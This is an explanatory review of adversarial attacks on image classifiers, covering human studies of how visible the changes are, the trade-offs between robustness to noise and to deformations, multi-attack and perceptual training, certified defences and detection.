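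The study covered five narrow threat models: l-infinity noise, l2 noise, stAdv, ReColorAdv, and changes to the frequency values stored in a JPEG file. It also covered two attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues designed to work within an LPIPS limit. Perceptual PGD takes projected steps, much like ordinary PGD. The Lagrangian attack adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and increases that penalty until the image is within the limit. The researchers tested each attack at three limits. For the five narrow threat models, they used a classifier adversarially trained against the attack being tested. For the two LPIPS attacks, they used one trained against LPIPS-limited changes.

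| Attack | Limits (small, medium, large) | Pairs called "different" |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise | 2, 4, 8 grey levels | 7%, 11%, 39% |
| l2 noise | 600, 1,200, 2,400 grey levels | 8%, 12%, 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6%, 16%, 51% |
| stAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8%, 17%, 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% |
| Lagrangian attack | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% |

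For each attack and limit, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs that people called different. The linear correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet and almost as high with ResNet-50. Even a network with random weights gave a distance that matched people's answers better than the l2 norm did.

The correlation of 0.94 concerns averages, so it supports using LPIPS to judge whether one attack setting is generally more visible than another. It doesn't show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice the change in a particular photograph, because averaging removes the differences between photographs.

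Attacks with the same LPIPS limit differed in how visible their changes were. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed a difference in 9% of pairs for Perceptual PGD and 27% for the Lagrangian attack. Part of this gap may arise because the Lagrangian attack comes closer to the limit. At the medium limits, the rate ranged from 9% to 42%, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe the small, medium and large limits as similarly visible across attacks.

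The results for ReColorAdv at the medium and large limits also cast doubt on Laidlaw and Feizi's untested claim that their recoloured pictures are almost indistinguishable from the originals.

### Rating noise side by side

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) presents a public database for testing similarity measures. Its 360 images were made from 12 ImageNet photographs, each cropped to 299 by 299 pixels and altered with six attacks at five strengths. The attacks include the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and all six add noise.

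Eighteen people rated the pictures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They saw the original on the left and the altered picture on the right, knew which was which, and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Fezza and colleagues averaged the ratings for each picture and compared them with fifteen established similarity measures and three pixel norms. The table shows the linear correlation, calculated after fitting a curve to each measure, and the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pictures.

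| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| l2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| l0 norm | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| l-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that the other measures should replace them. Their results support this for l-infinity but hardly for l2. PSNR, the second-best measure in the table, is the l2 distance on a logarithmic scale. It ranks pictures of equal size in the same order as l2, so the two have the same rank correlation. Both ranked the pictures better than SSIM did.

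The l2 norm probably did well because the pictures differed mainly in how much noise they contained, and a measure of total noise can order such pictures correctly. All six attacks use gradients to choose noise for the whole picture, and the noise ranged from invisible to severe. But when Sen and colleagues varied where the changes were and how many pixels they covered, no pixel norm gave consistent results.

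### Rating one picture at a time

In *SCOOTER*, participants judged each picture without seeing its original. The framework starts from a definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Take a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and apply a transformation that has no pixel-norm limit. The result x' qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Semantic preservation: people most often give x' the same label as x.
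- Attack success: the model gives x' a different label from the one that people most often give it.
- Δ-imperceptibility: people's average rating of how modified the altered pictures look differs from their average rating of the originals by at most a tolerance Δ.

Semantic preservation corresponds to "label-preserving", and Δ-imperceptibility comes closest to "unsuspicious". Because the tolerance applies to averages, an attack can meet it even if a few of its pictures look odd. The altered pictures are also compared with ordinary pictures from the same source. Many ImageNet pictures are old, blurred or badly lit, so an altered picture with the same faults would not stand out among them.

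Participants came from Prolific, an online service for paid studies. They first took a colour-blindness test and had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 unaltered and 50 attacked photographs on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further pictures served as attention checks. In all, 346 people completed the six main experiments, one for each attack.

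Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv randomly shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture until the model fails. NCF gives each region colours that are realistic for that kind of object, and cAdv steers a network that colours pictures automatically. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. All six had to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against l-infinity noise of up to 4 grey levels.

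### Why a non-significant difference proves nothing

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for showing that two things are alike. A difference is significant when the data would be surprising if there were no difference. A non-significant result may mean that altered and real pictures look equally authentic, or that the study had too few participants to detect the difference.

Suppose a small study finds that real pictures score 0.5 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 1.1. The result is not statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the true gap could still be more than a full point. A very large study might find a gap of 0.05, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. That result is significant, although a difference that small hardly matters.

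*SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test called "two one-sided tests". It assumes at the start that the ratings differ by more than an agreed margin, and both tests must reject this. With a margin of 0.2, one test must rule out that real pictures score more than 0.2 points above altered ones, and the other that they score more than 0.2 below. In the examples above, the large study would pass and the small one would fail.

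The researchers derived the margin from the first three experiments. For each attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average rating of real pictures. No group's average differed from the average for all participants by more than about 0.2. A gap within the margin is therefore no larger than the variation between groups of raters. This doesn't show that people would consider such a gap unimportant, but the observed gaps were so large that a somewhat different margin would not have changed any result.

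### How the six attacks did

| Attack | Fooled the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

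All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and the results are strong evidence that the altered pictures look different from real ones. Failing the test does not prove this by itself, just as a non-significant difference does not prove that pictures look the same. But even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. For every attack, the test of whether real pictures score no more than 0.2 points higher gave a p-value of 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

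NCF fooled the model most often and looked the most heavily edited, with strong colours spread across the whole picture. AdvPP, which mainly sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds, was the hardest to spot but fooled the model on only 8% of pictures. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments trusted real photographs less and took about 23 minutes instead of the usual 18 or 19, which suggests they found the task harder.

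A seventh experiment, with 50 more participants, tested an attack that is built using other networks and stops as soon as the change is large enough to fool them. It fooled the ResNet-50 on only 3.6% of pictures. The gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than for AdvPP but still too large to pass.

The choice of model probably made the attacks more visible. Fooling an adversarially trained network can require larger changes than fooling the ordinary networks that earlier papers often attacked. The researchers note that the colour changes look less pronounced in the original papers' sample pictures. They suggest the difference in models and a favourable choice of samples as possible reasons. The results refute the general claim that these attacks are imperceptible, but they don't show how the same attacks would look against an undefended network.

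### GPT-4o and automatic scores

The researchers also gave the pictures to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, one at a time and with much the same instructions as the participants. It rated 96% of real pictures as real. It flagged between 89% and 95% of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. On average, it rated AdvPP pictures as more likely real than modified (+0.50), whereas people rated them as modified (−0.52).

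A check with GPT-4o costs at most about $5 per attack, compared with about $293 for a human study, so it is a cheap way to expose obviously visible attacks. But as AdvPP shows, a good score from GPT-4o is not evidence that people would be fooled.

Automatic measures did worse at matching human judgments. *SCOOTER* combined eight of them into an overall ranking, which put NCF first and AdvPP and ACA last, almost the reverse of the human ranking. Most of the eight compare whole sets of pictures. One of these, the Fréchet distance, measures how far apart two sets are in a network's internal features, and smaller is meant to be better. It was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP.

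Unequal numbers of pictures may explain part of this reversal. The original set had 2,966 photographs from nearly 1,000 categories. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 of them and AdvPP on about 240. Even if they look authentic, 240 pictures cannot match the variety of nearly 3,000, so NCF's low distance may partly reflect its success rate.

A separate analysis avoids this problem by comparing each altered picture with its own original. It tested 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, against the average human rating of each picture. TOPIQ, a neural-network measure, did best overall, but its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks. LPIPS was not the best measure for any attack, and SSIM was the worst for SemAdv, at 0.07.

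These low correlations are compatible with the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues reported, because they compared averages across attacks of very different strengths, while this analysis compared single pictures from the same attack at the same setting, where visibility varies less. The human averages for NCF pictures were also unreliable, because each picture had fewer than two ratings on average. But AdvPP pictures had about ten ratings each and the correlations were still close to zero, so scarce ratings can't be the whole explanation.

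The participants also judged the pictures without seeing the originals, whereas SSIM and LPIPS measure how far a picture is from its original. A red car turned blue can look believable even though it is further from its original than a face turned slightly green, which can look wrong at once.

### What each test design measures

An altered picture can pass one human test and fail another. The table compares the main test designs and gives, for each, the result that would indicate an imperceptible change.

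| Study | What participants saw | What they decided | Result for an imperceptible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Both pictures for two seconds | Which looked more realistic | Altered picture chosen 50% of the time |
| Aydin and colleagues | A pair, with no time limit | Same or slightly distorted | "Same" for 87% of pairs, as for identical pictures |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | One picture after the other, a second each | Same or different | "Different" for 4.1% of pairs, as for identical pictures |
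| Fezza and colleagues | Both pictures side by side | How visible and annoying the damage was | A rating close to 5 |
| *SCOOTER* | One picture alone | How real or modified it looked | A rating within 0.2 of real pictures |

Paired comparison tests whether a changed picture is indistinguishable from the original if participants must report any difference, not just pick the more realistic picture. Time limits weaken the test. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for one second, with a blank screen in between, so a low share of "different" answers doesn't establish that someone with more time would see nothing. Fezza and colleagues' laboratory design made differences easier to find, but they report no ratings of identical pairs, which would have shown how often people report damage that isn't there.

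Rating one picture at a time tests whether it is unsuspicious, not whether it matches the original. ACA's pictures only vaguely resemble the originals, so a side-by-side test would expose them immediately, yet their gap in ratings was the second smallest of the six. The ratings also don't show that the attacks preserve the label, since participants never had to name the object in the picture.

The participants in *SCOOTER* were more suspicious than most viewers, and presumably noticed more than someone scrolling through a website would. They knew that some pictures were edited, had seen examples of editing, and could earn a place on a leaderboard by spotting it. The instructions also told them to count greyscale pictures as modified, although such pictures are common.

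### Deformations remain poorly tested

Human data are much better for noise and recolouring than for deformations. All 360 pictures in the database of Fezza and colleagues contain additive noise, and *SCOOTER* includes no rotation or flow-field attack. The evidence on flow fields comes from stAdv, and the results differ widely. Its altered pictures came close to passing the two-second test by Xiao and colleagues but fell far short of passing the untimed test by Aydin and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues found that participants judged stAdv pairs to be different 4 to 33 percentage points more often than identical pairs, depending on the attack's limit.

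These differences could come from the viewing time, the question asked, the size of the deformation or the choice of photographs. No two of the studies kept enough of these the same to tell which. None of the studies rotated or shifted the whole picture, so researchers who report the LPIPS distance of a rotated picture are relying on a measure that Laidlaw and colleagues checked against human judgments for only one kind of deformation, at three strengths.

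## Whether robustness to one family protects against the other

A network trained to resist one family of attacks gets little protection against the other. Training on noise helps somewhat against flow fields, while training on flow fields hardly helps against noise. Training on both works better, but an attacker who combines noise with a transformation can undo much of the gain.

### Training on one kind of attack

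Jordan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noise of up to 8 grey levels, on flow fields of up to 1.6 pixels, and on both together. They then attacked each network in all three ways. The combined attack can use the full noise budget and the full flow budget on the same picture.

| Network trained on | Unaltered pictures | Noise | Flow | Noise and flow together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 92.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
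| Noise | 81.3% | 38.1% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Flow | 83.6% | 0.4% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Noise and flow together | 82.1% | 36.7% | 24.3% | 9.7% |

The network trained on both noise and flow attacks did almost as well against noise as the network trained only on noise, and slightly better against flow than the network trained only on flow. Jordan and colleagues' flow results therefore don't support their claim that the best defence against any attack is a network trained on that attack alone. The jointly trained network's main weakness was the combined attack, which reduced its accuracy to 9.7%.

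Combining rotations and shifts with noise also does more damage than using noise alone or rotations and shifts alone. The noise-trained network's accuracy was 58.9% under rotations and shifts, 38.1% under noise, and 18.7% under all of them together.

Combining attacks doesn't have to make the changes more visible. An attack with half the noise budget and half the flow budget reduced the joint network's accuracy to 28.2%, compared with 36.1% for the full noise budget alone. The combined attack's images were also closer to the originals, by about 6% in LPIPS, and SSIM showed the same direction. In another test, the attacker had no fixed limits and looked for the smallest LPIPS distance that would fool the noise-trained network. Allowing flow as well as noise reduced that distance by about a third. Jordan and colleagues measured these gains in similarity only with computed scores and didn't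 test the combined images on people.

Other experiments show the same imbalance between noise and flow. The table gives results for l-infinity noise and stAdv from Laidlaw and colleagues and from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025).

| Experiment | Trained on noise: under noise | Trained on noise: under flow | Trained on flow: under flow | Trained on flow: under noise |
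|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 49.0% | 4.8% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, 100 ImageNet categories | 55.7% | 4.6% | 65.3% | 2.6% |
| *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* | 58.4% | 43.5% | 69.8% | 1.5% |

The accuracy of noise-trained networks under flow ranges from 5% to 43%, perhaps because the experiments used different flow limits. Flow-trained networks never kept more than 3% accuracy under noise, probably because a flow field barely changes flat areas such as sky, so these networks never learn to ignore noise there. Noise, however, can reproduce the effect of a very small displacement at an edge.

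*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* also tested the noise-trained network on twelve kinds of attack. Its average accuracy was 61.7%, but it resisted all twelve on only 13.2% of images. An attacker can choose whichever attack works, so the 13.2% figure is a better measure of security.

### Flow and rotation behave differently

Sun and colleagues trained networks on PGD noise and tested them on flow fields and on whole-image transformations such as rotations and shifts. Each number in the table is an average over several attack strengths.

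| Accuracy before and after training on noise | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under noise | 29% → 98% | 1% → 70% | 5% → 82% |
| Under flow | 14% → 38% | 9% → 72% | 35% → 88% |
| Under rotations and shifts | 17% → 13% | 57% → 19% | 50% → 22% |

Training on noise improved resistance to flow on all three datasets but reduced resistance to rotations and shifts. To explain this, Sun and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for the correct label. In noise-trained networks, a few pixels around the object's outline had most of the influence. Flow-trained networks also relied on outlines, though less cleanly. In networks trained on rotations and shifts, influence was spread over much more of the image.

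The trade-off with rotation is doubtful on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for rotations, and such searches often get stuck on ordinary networks. If training on noise smooths the loss, the same search may work better, and accuracy would fall even if the network had become no more fragile. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid search, which doesn't rely on gradients, and found ordinary and noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks about equally fragile, though on MNIST training on noise made networks much more fragile.

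### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use a simple model in which no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Each input has one strong feature, many weak ones, and a label of +1 or −1.

Suppose the strong feature equals the label in 95% of cases, and there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a variance of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

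An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02. Their total then has the wrong sign about 98% of the time, while the strong feature can only fall from 1 to 0.96. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 into −1, but can change the weak features' total, which is typically around 200, by only 2.

A classifier can resist the l-infinity attack by relying on the strong feature, or the l1 attack by relying on the weak ones, but it can't resist both. After the l-infinity attack, an input with the label +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.02. After the l1 attack, an input with the label −1 has the same distribution. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least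 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for noise combined with rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, like pixels. Moving the weak features has no effect, because they all follow the same distribution, but an attacker can hide the strong feature by moving it among them. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, the strong feature can land in any of 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all 49 and rely on the remaining weak features, but l-infinity noise then defeats it. With N possible positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

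Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their model is much simpler than real data and doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Only experiments can show how large the conflict is for real images.

### Training on several attacks at once

Researchers tried two ways of training a model on several attacks. One trains only on the altered version of each picture that has the highest loss, and the other trains on all the altered versions. On CIFAR-10, they used l-infinity noise of up to 4 grey levels, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and tested the rotations and shifts with a full grid search.

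A network trained only on noise had 71% accuracy under noise and about 9% under rotations and shifts. The ordinary network had 5.9% accuracy under rotations and shifts, so a grid search again showed no sign that training on noise makes a CIFAR-10 network more fragile to them. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had about 83% accuracy under those and 0% under noise.

A single network that matched both specialists could resist both attacks on up to 71% of pictures. Training on the version with the highest loss achieved 65.7%. On MNIST, the same method achieved 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%. These gaps are only 5 to 8 points, so the conflict is much milder in these experiments than in the simple model.

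These figures are for an attacker who chooses either noise or a transformation for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who uses part of each, for example 40% of the rotation and shift range and 60% of the noise budget. This reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

Splitting the budget between two kinds of noise helped the attacker much less. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity and l1 noise, it reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. The linear model explains why. Each kind of noise lowers the score by its budget times the dual norm of the weights, so a split attack lowers it by at most a weighted average of the two drops, which can't exceed the larger one. The argument fails for rotations, because moving a feature changes which weight applies to it.

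In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, the attacker didn't have to split a perturbation budget between the two families, which helps explain why the combined attack was so effective.

Robustness to different kinds of noise can also conflict. On MNIST, separate networks can resist l1, l2 and l-infinity noise well, but a single network trained on all three resisted all of them on only about half the digits. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the network's first layer, which learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and l-infinity noise of 0.3 can't lift them above the threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels well above it, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so a gradient search doesn't find these changes. Training therefore made the network appear robust to l1 and l2 noise, but gradient-free attacks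 broke it.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) later compared training methods and found that alternating between attacks during training was essential for balancing robustness to the two families. Even the best method performed worse than specialised networks in every setting except noise combined with rotations and shifts.

### Training within a perceptual distance

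Training on a list of attacks takes longer with each attack added, and the list may leave out the one an attacker uses. In perceptual adversarial training, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the list with a single limit on LPIPS distance, so t(x) in the training formula becomes the set of all images within that distance of x.

To find a damaging picture in this set, the attack starts from x with a little random noise and takes ten gradient steps. The steps raise the loss minus a penalty for exceeding the LPIPS limit, and the penalty's weight grows from 1 to 10. The attack doesn't project the result back inside the limit, so some training pictures are slightly outside it. Training attacks only pictures that the network currently classifies correctly, which saves time and preserves more of its ordinary accuracy.

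The table compares training with two versions of LPIPS to more conventional training on CIFAR-10. One version uses the activations of the network being trained, so the distance changes as the network learns. The other uses a separate AlexNet. The last column gives the share of images on which a network resisted all four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All four |
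|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| All four attacks, using the highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| LPIPS from the network itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The networks trained within an LPIPS limit were not trained on any of the four attacks, but they resisted all four at least as often as the network that was. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their method also took a quarter of the time. On 100 ImageNet categories, with changes to JPEG files as a fifth attack, the network using its own activations resisted every attack on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for the best conventionally trained network.

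Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by noting that noise, flow and recolouring that are about equally visible have very different pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances. A norm ball large enough to include all of them would be too large to train on, but a moderate LPIPS limit covers most of them.

The AlexNet version's lead on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the training limit. In the main experiment, the average test attack had an LPIPS distance only 13% above that limit. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.7 reduced the share of images on which the network resisted all four attacks from 27.8% to 16.7%. A larger training limit also explains why the AlexNet version resisted stAdv better than a network trained on stAdv itself. Doubling the stAdv network's training limit raised its accuracy against stAdv from 53.9% to 76.1%, above the AlexNet version's 64.5%.

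The method has clear drawbacks. An ordinary network scored 94.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 82.4% and 71.6% for the two perceptual versions. Both versions also scored about 20 points lower against l-infinity noise than a network trained only on that noise. Training the version that uses its own activations took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for the ImageNet categories.

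Neither version resisted most of the changes it was supposed to cover. The Lagrangian attack, which searches directly within an LPIPS limit, reduced their accuracy to 2.1% and 9.8% on CIFAR-10, and the better ImageNet result was 2.4%. Training within a broad limit therefore gives useful protection against several weaker attacks but very little against one that searches the whole set of allowed changes.

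### Proofs for noise

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that a picture's label is safe, but only against the kind of change it was built for.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to certify large networks against l2 noise. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half, the label can't change for any additive perturbation with an l2 size below

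R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

When an attacker adds δ to the picture, every noisy copy shifts by δ. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the copies with the winning label from the rest. The winning label's share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which reaches one half when the l2 norm of δ equals R.

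The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. If σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100 copies, the radius would be 0.38.

An l2 radius of 0.62 on a CIFAR-10 picture covers every l-infinity perturbation of up to about 2.8 grey levels. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers only those of up to 0.4 grey levels. It offers no useful protection against movement, because shifting a half-black, half-white CIFAR-10 picture by one pixel changes it by 9.8 in l2, about 16 times the radius.

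### Proofs for rotations and deformations

A defender could smooth over angles by rotating the copies at random, without adding noise to the pixel values. The same formula would then give a limit in degrees. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the same p, the limit would be about 25 degrees.

The proof requires transformations to combine exactly, so that rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives the same picture as rotating by 15. On a computer they don't, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and blurs the picture slightly. Half-pixel shifts have the same problem. For example, shifting a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two results differ by 0.61 in l2, so the error from one bright pixel is almost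 as large as the radius in the example above.

A defender can deal with interpolation by going back to pixel noise and certifying a fine grid of angles. A grid from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 0.01 has 6,001 angles, and any angle in between is within 0.005 degrees of one of them. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 0.005 degrees moves no sampling point by more than 0.002 pixels. Even at maximum contrast, this changes each pixel value by at most 0.0027 and the whole image by at most 0.15 in l2 norm.

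To be 99.9% confident about all 6,001 angles at once, the defender needs much higher confidence for each one. This lowers the radius from 0.62 to 0.54, assuming that all 1,000 noisy copies get the correct label at every grid angle. Since 0.54 is larger than 0.15, the certificates also cover every angle between grid angles. The calculation takes about six million network runs per picture, but a tighter estimate of the picture's actual contrast would allow a coarser grid.

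The certificate also covers rotation combined with noise. After any rotation of up to 30 degrees, an l2 radius of at least 0.39 remains, so an attacker who then adds noise smaller than that still cannot change the label.

Certifying several transformations together takes much more computation. To include shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction with the same precision, the defender would need steps of about 0.0027 pixels, which gives about 2,200 positions horizontally and as many vertically. Combined with the 6,001 angles, that makes about 30 billion pictures to certify.

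A flow field has thousands of parameters, too many to cover with a grid. The method of Ruoss and colleagues, which follows ranges of pixel values through the network, doesn't need a grid, but large rotations are hard for it too. As the angle varies from −30 to 30 degrees, a point 10 pixels from the centre moves along an arc more than 10 pixels long, so the corresponding pixel can take almost any value found along that arc. The defender therefore has to split the range of angles into small pieces and certify each one.

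Tramèr and Boneh noted in 2019 that certified accuracies were much lower than the accuracies of adversarially trained models under attack. They expected the gap to widen when certifying robustness to several kinds of perturbation.

### Sending each attack to a different part of the network

Recent work on mixed attacks tries to avoid using one set of weights for conflicting goals. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) study the conflict between resisting noise and resisting recolouring, starting from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Resisting noise requires a small gradient in every direction. Resisting recolouring requires a gradient close to zero in the directions that change colour, but the network still needs some gradient along features that separate the classes.

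Suppose a useful feature points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is its colour part, and the gradient must have a component of at least 1 along it. The smallest such gradient has length 1. If the gradient must also have no colour part, only the second number contributes, and the smallest length rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25, so ignoring colour makes the network 25% more sensitive to l2 noise. The argument holds only for small changes and if the useful feature depends partly on colour.

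Xie and colleagues found a severe trade-off in earlier joint training methods on CIFAR-100. One method gave 25.5% accuracy under l-infinity noise, as high as a model trained only against that noise, but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Another gave 30.3% under the colour attack and 4.7% under the noise.

Their own method relies on a difference between the attacks, which is that noise mostly changes fine detail while recolouring changes large areas gradually. It groups known attacks by these patterns and trains a small classifier to recognise the groups. The classifier sends each picture through filters trained for the group it selects. The method achieved 13.6% accuracy under noise and 37.4% under the colour attack.

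The balance is much better, but accuracy under noise is still about half that of a specialist. The system also sends each picture to a single set of filters. It may therefore do worse on a picture that is both noisy and recoloured, and separate tests of noise and recolouring can't rule this out.

Some other recent methods keep a single set of weights and change how training uses the attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes two existing shortcuts: picking one attack at random each time, or favouring the attacks that the network resists least. The second takes a lot of computation when there are many kinds of attack. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for l1, l2 and l-infinity noise. It reports the highest share of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly under all three attacks,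 at two sets of noise budgets. All three attacks are additive, so the result doesn't show whether the method helps against transformations.

### One network for several budgets

Robustness can also fail to carry over between different budgets of the same noise. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks against l-infinity noise of different sizes. The network trained at 1 grey level was 86.8% accurate at that budget but only 20.5% accurate at 8 levels. The network trained at 8 levels was 43.1% accurate at that budget, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84.1%, against 95.1% for an ordinary network.

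One proposal is a single network that takes the expected budget as a second input. A small added network turns the budget into a scale and an offset for each channel (one of the grids of numbers that a layer produces). This lets the main network behave differently at different budgets without changing its weights, and adds only 4.6% more parameters.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unaltered | 1 grey level | 2 | 4 | 8 |
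|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate network for each budget | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| One adjustable network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

The adjustable network did slightly better than the separate ones at every budget above zero. But with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the adjustable version kept 21.8% at a budget of 8 grey levels, while a network trained for that budget kept 39.6%.

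The defender also has to choose the budget setting before the picture reaches the network, without knowing how much noise an attacker has added. Hou and Liu report that the network still works well when the setting is wrong. But the 93.9% on unaltered pictures and the 45.2% under the strongest noise come from different settings, so a defender who must use one setting for every picture can't expect both.

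## Detecting the two kinds of perturbation automatically

A detection program can catch changes to a picture that people can't see and miss changes that they can. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, therefore separates human imperceptibility from machine imperceptibility, which means that a program can't tell the picture from an ordinary one. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) tested eight detection programs in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. On CIFAR-10, one program caught 74% of pictures with l2 noise of 0.25, which is about one grey level per value and practically invisible. Another caught only 2% of pictures altered by shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees, although a 30-degree tilt is obvious.

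The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial pictures that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered pictures that it flags. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures are adversarial, and a detector has an 85% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 85 adversarial pictures and 4,995 unaltered ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

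### Cues that fit additive noise

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. An additive attacker chooses the change to each pixel separately, which adds differences between neighbouring pixels, called high-frequency detail. One detector, NSS, computes 18 statistics of local contrast and learns which values indicate noise. Another, MagNet, trains a network to reproduce clean pictures. The network has not learned to reproduce adversarial noise, so a large difference between a picture and its reconstruction suggests an attack.

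Other programs change the picture slightly and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Adversarial noise depends on exact pixel values, so smoothing the picture or rounding those values often destroys the noise's effect while leaving the object recognizable.

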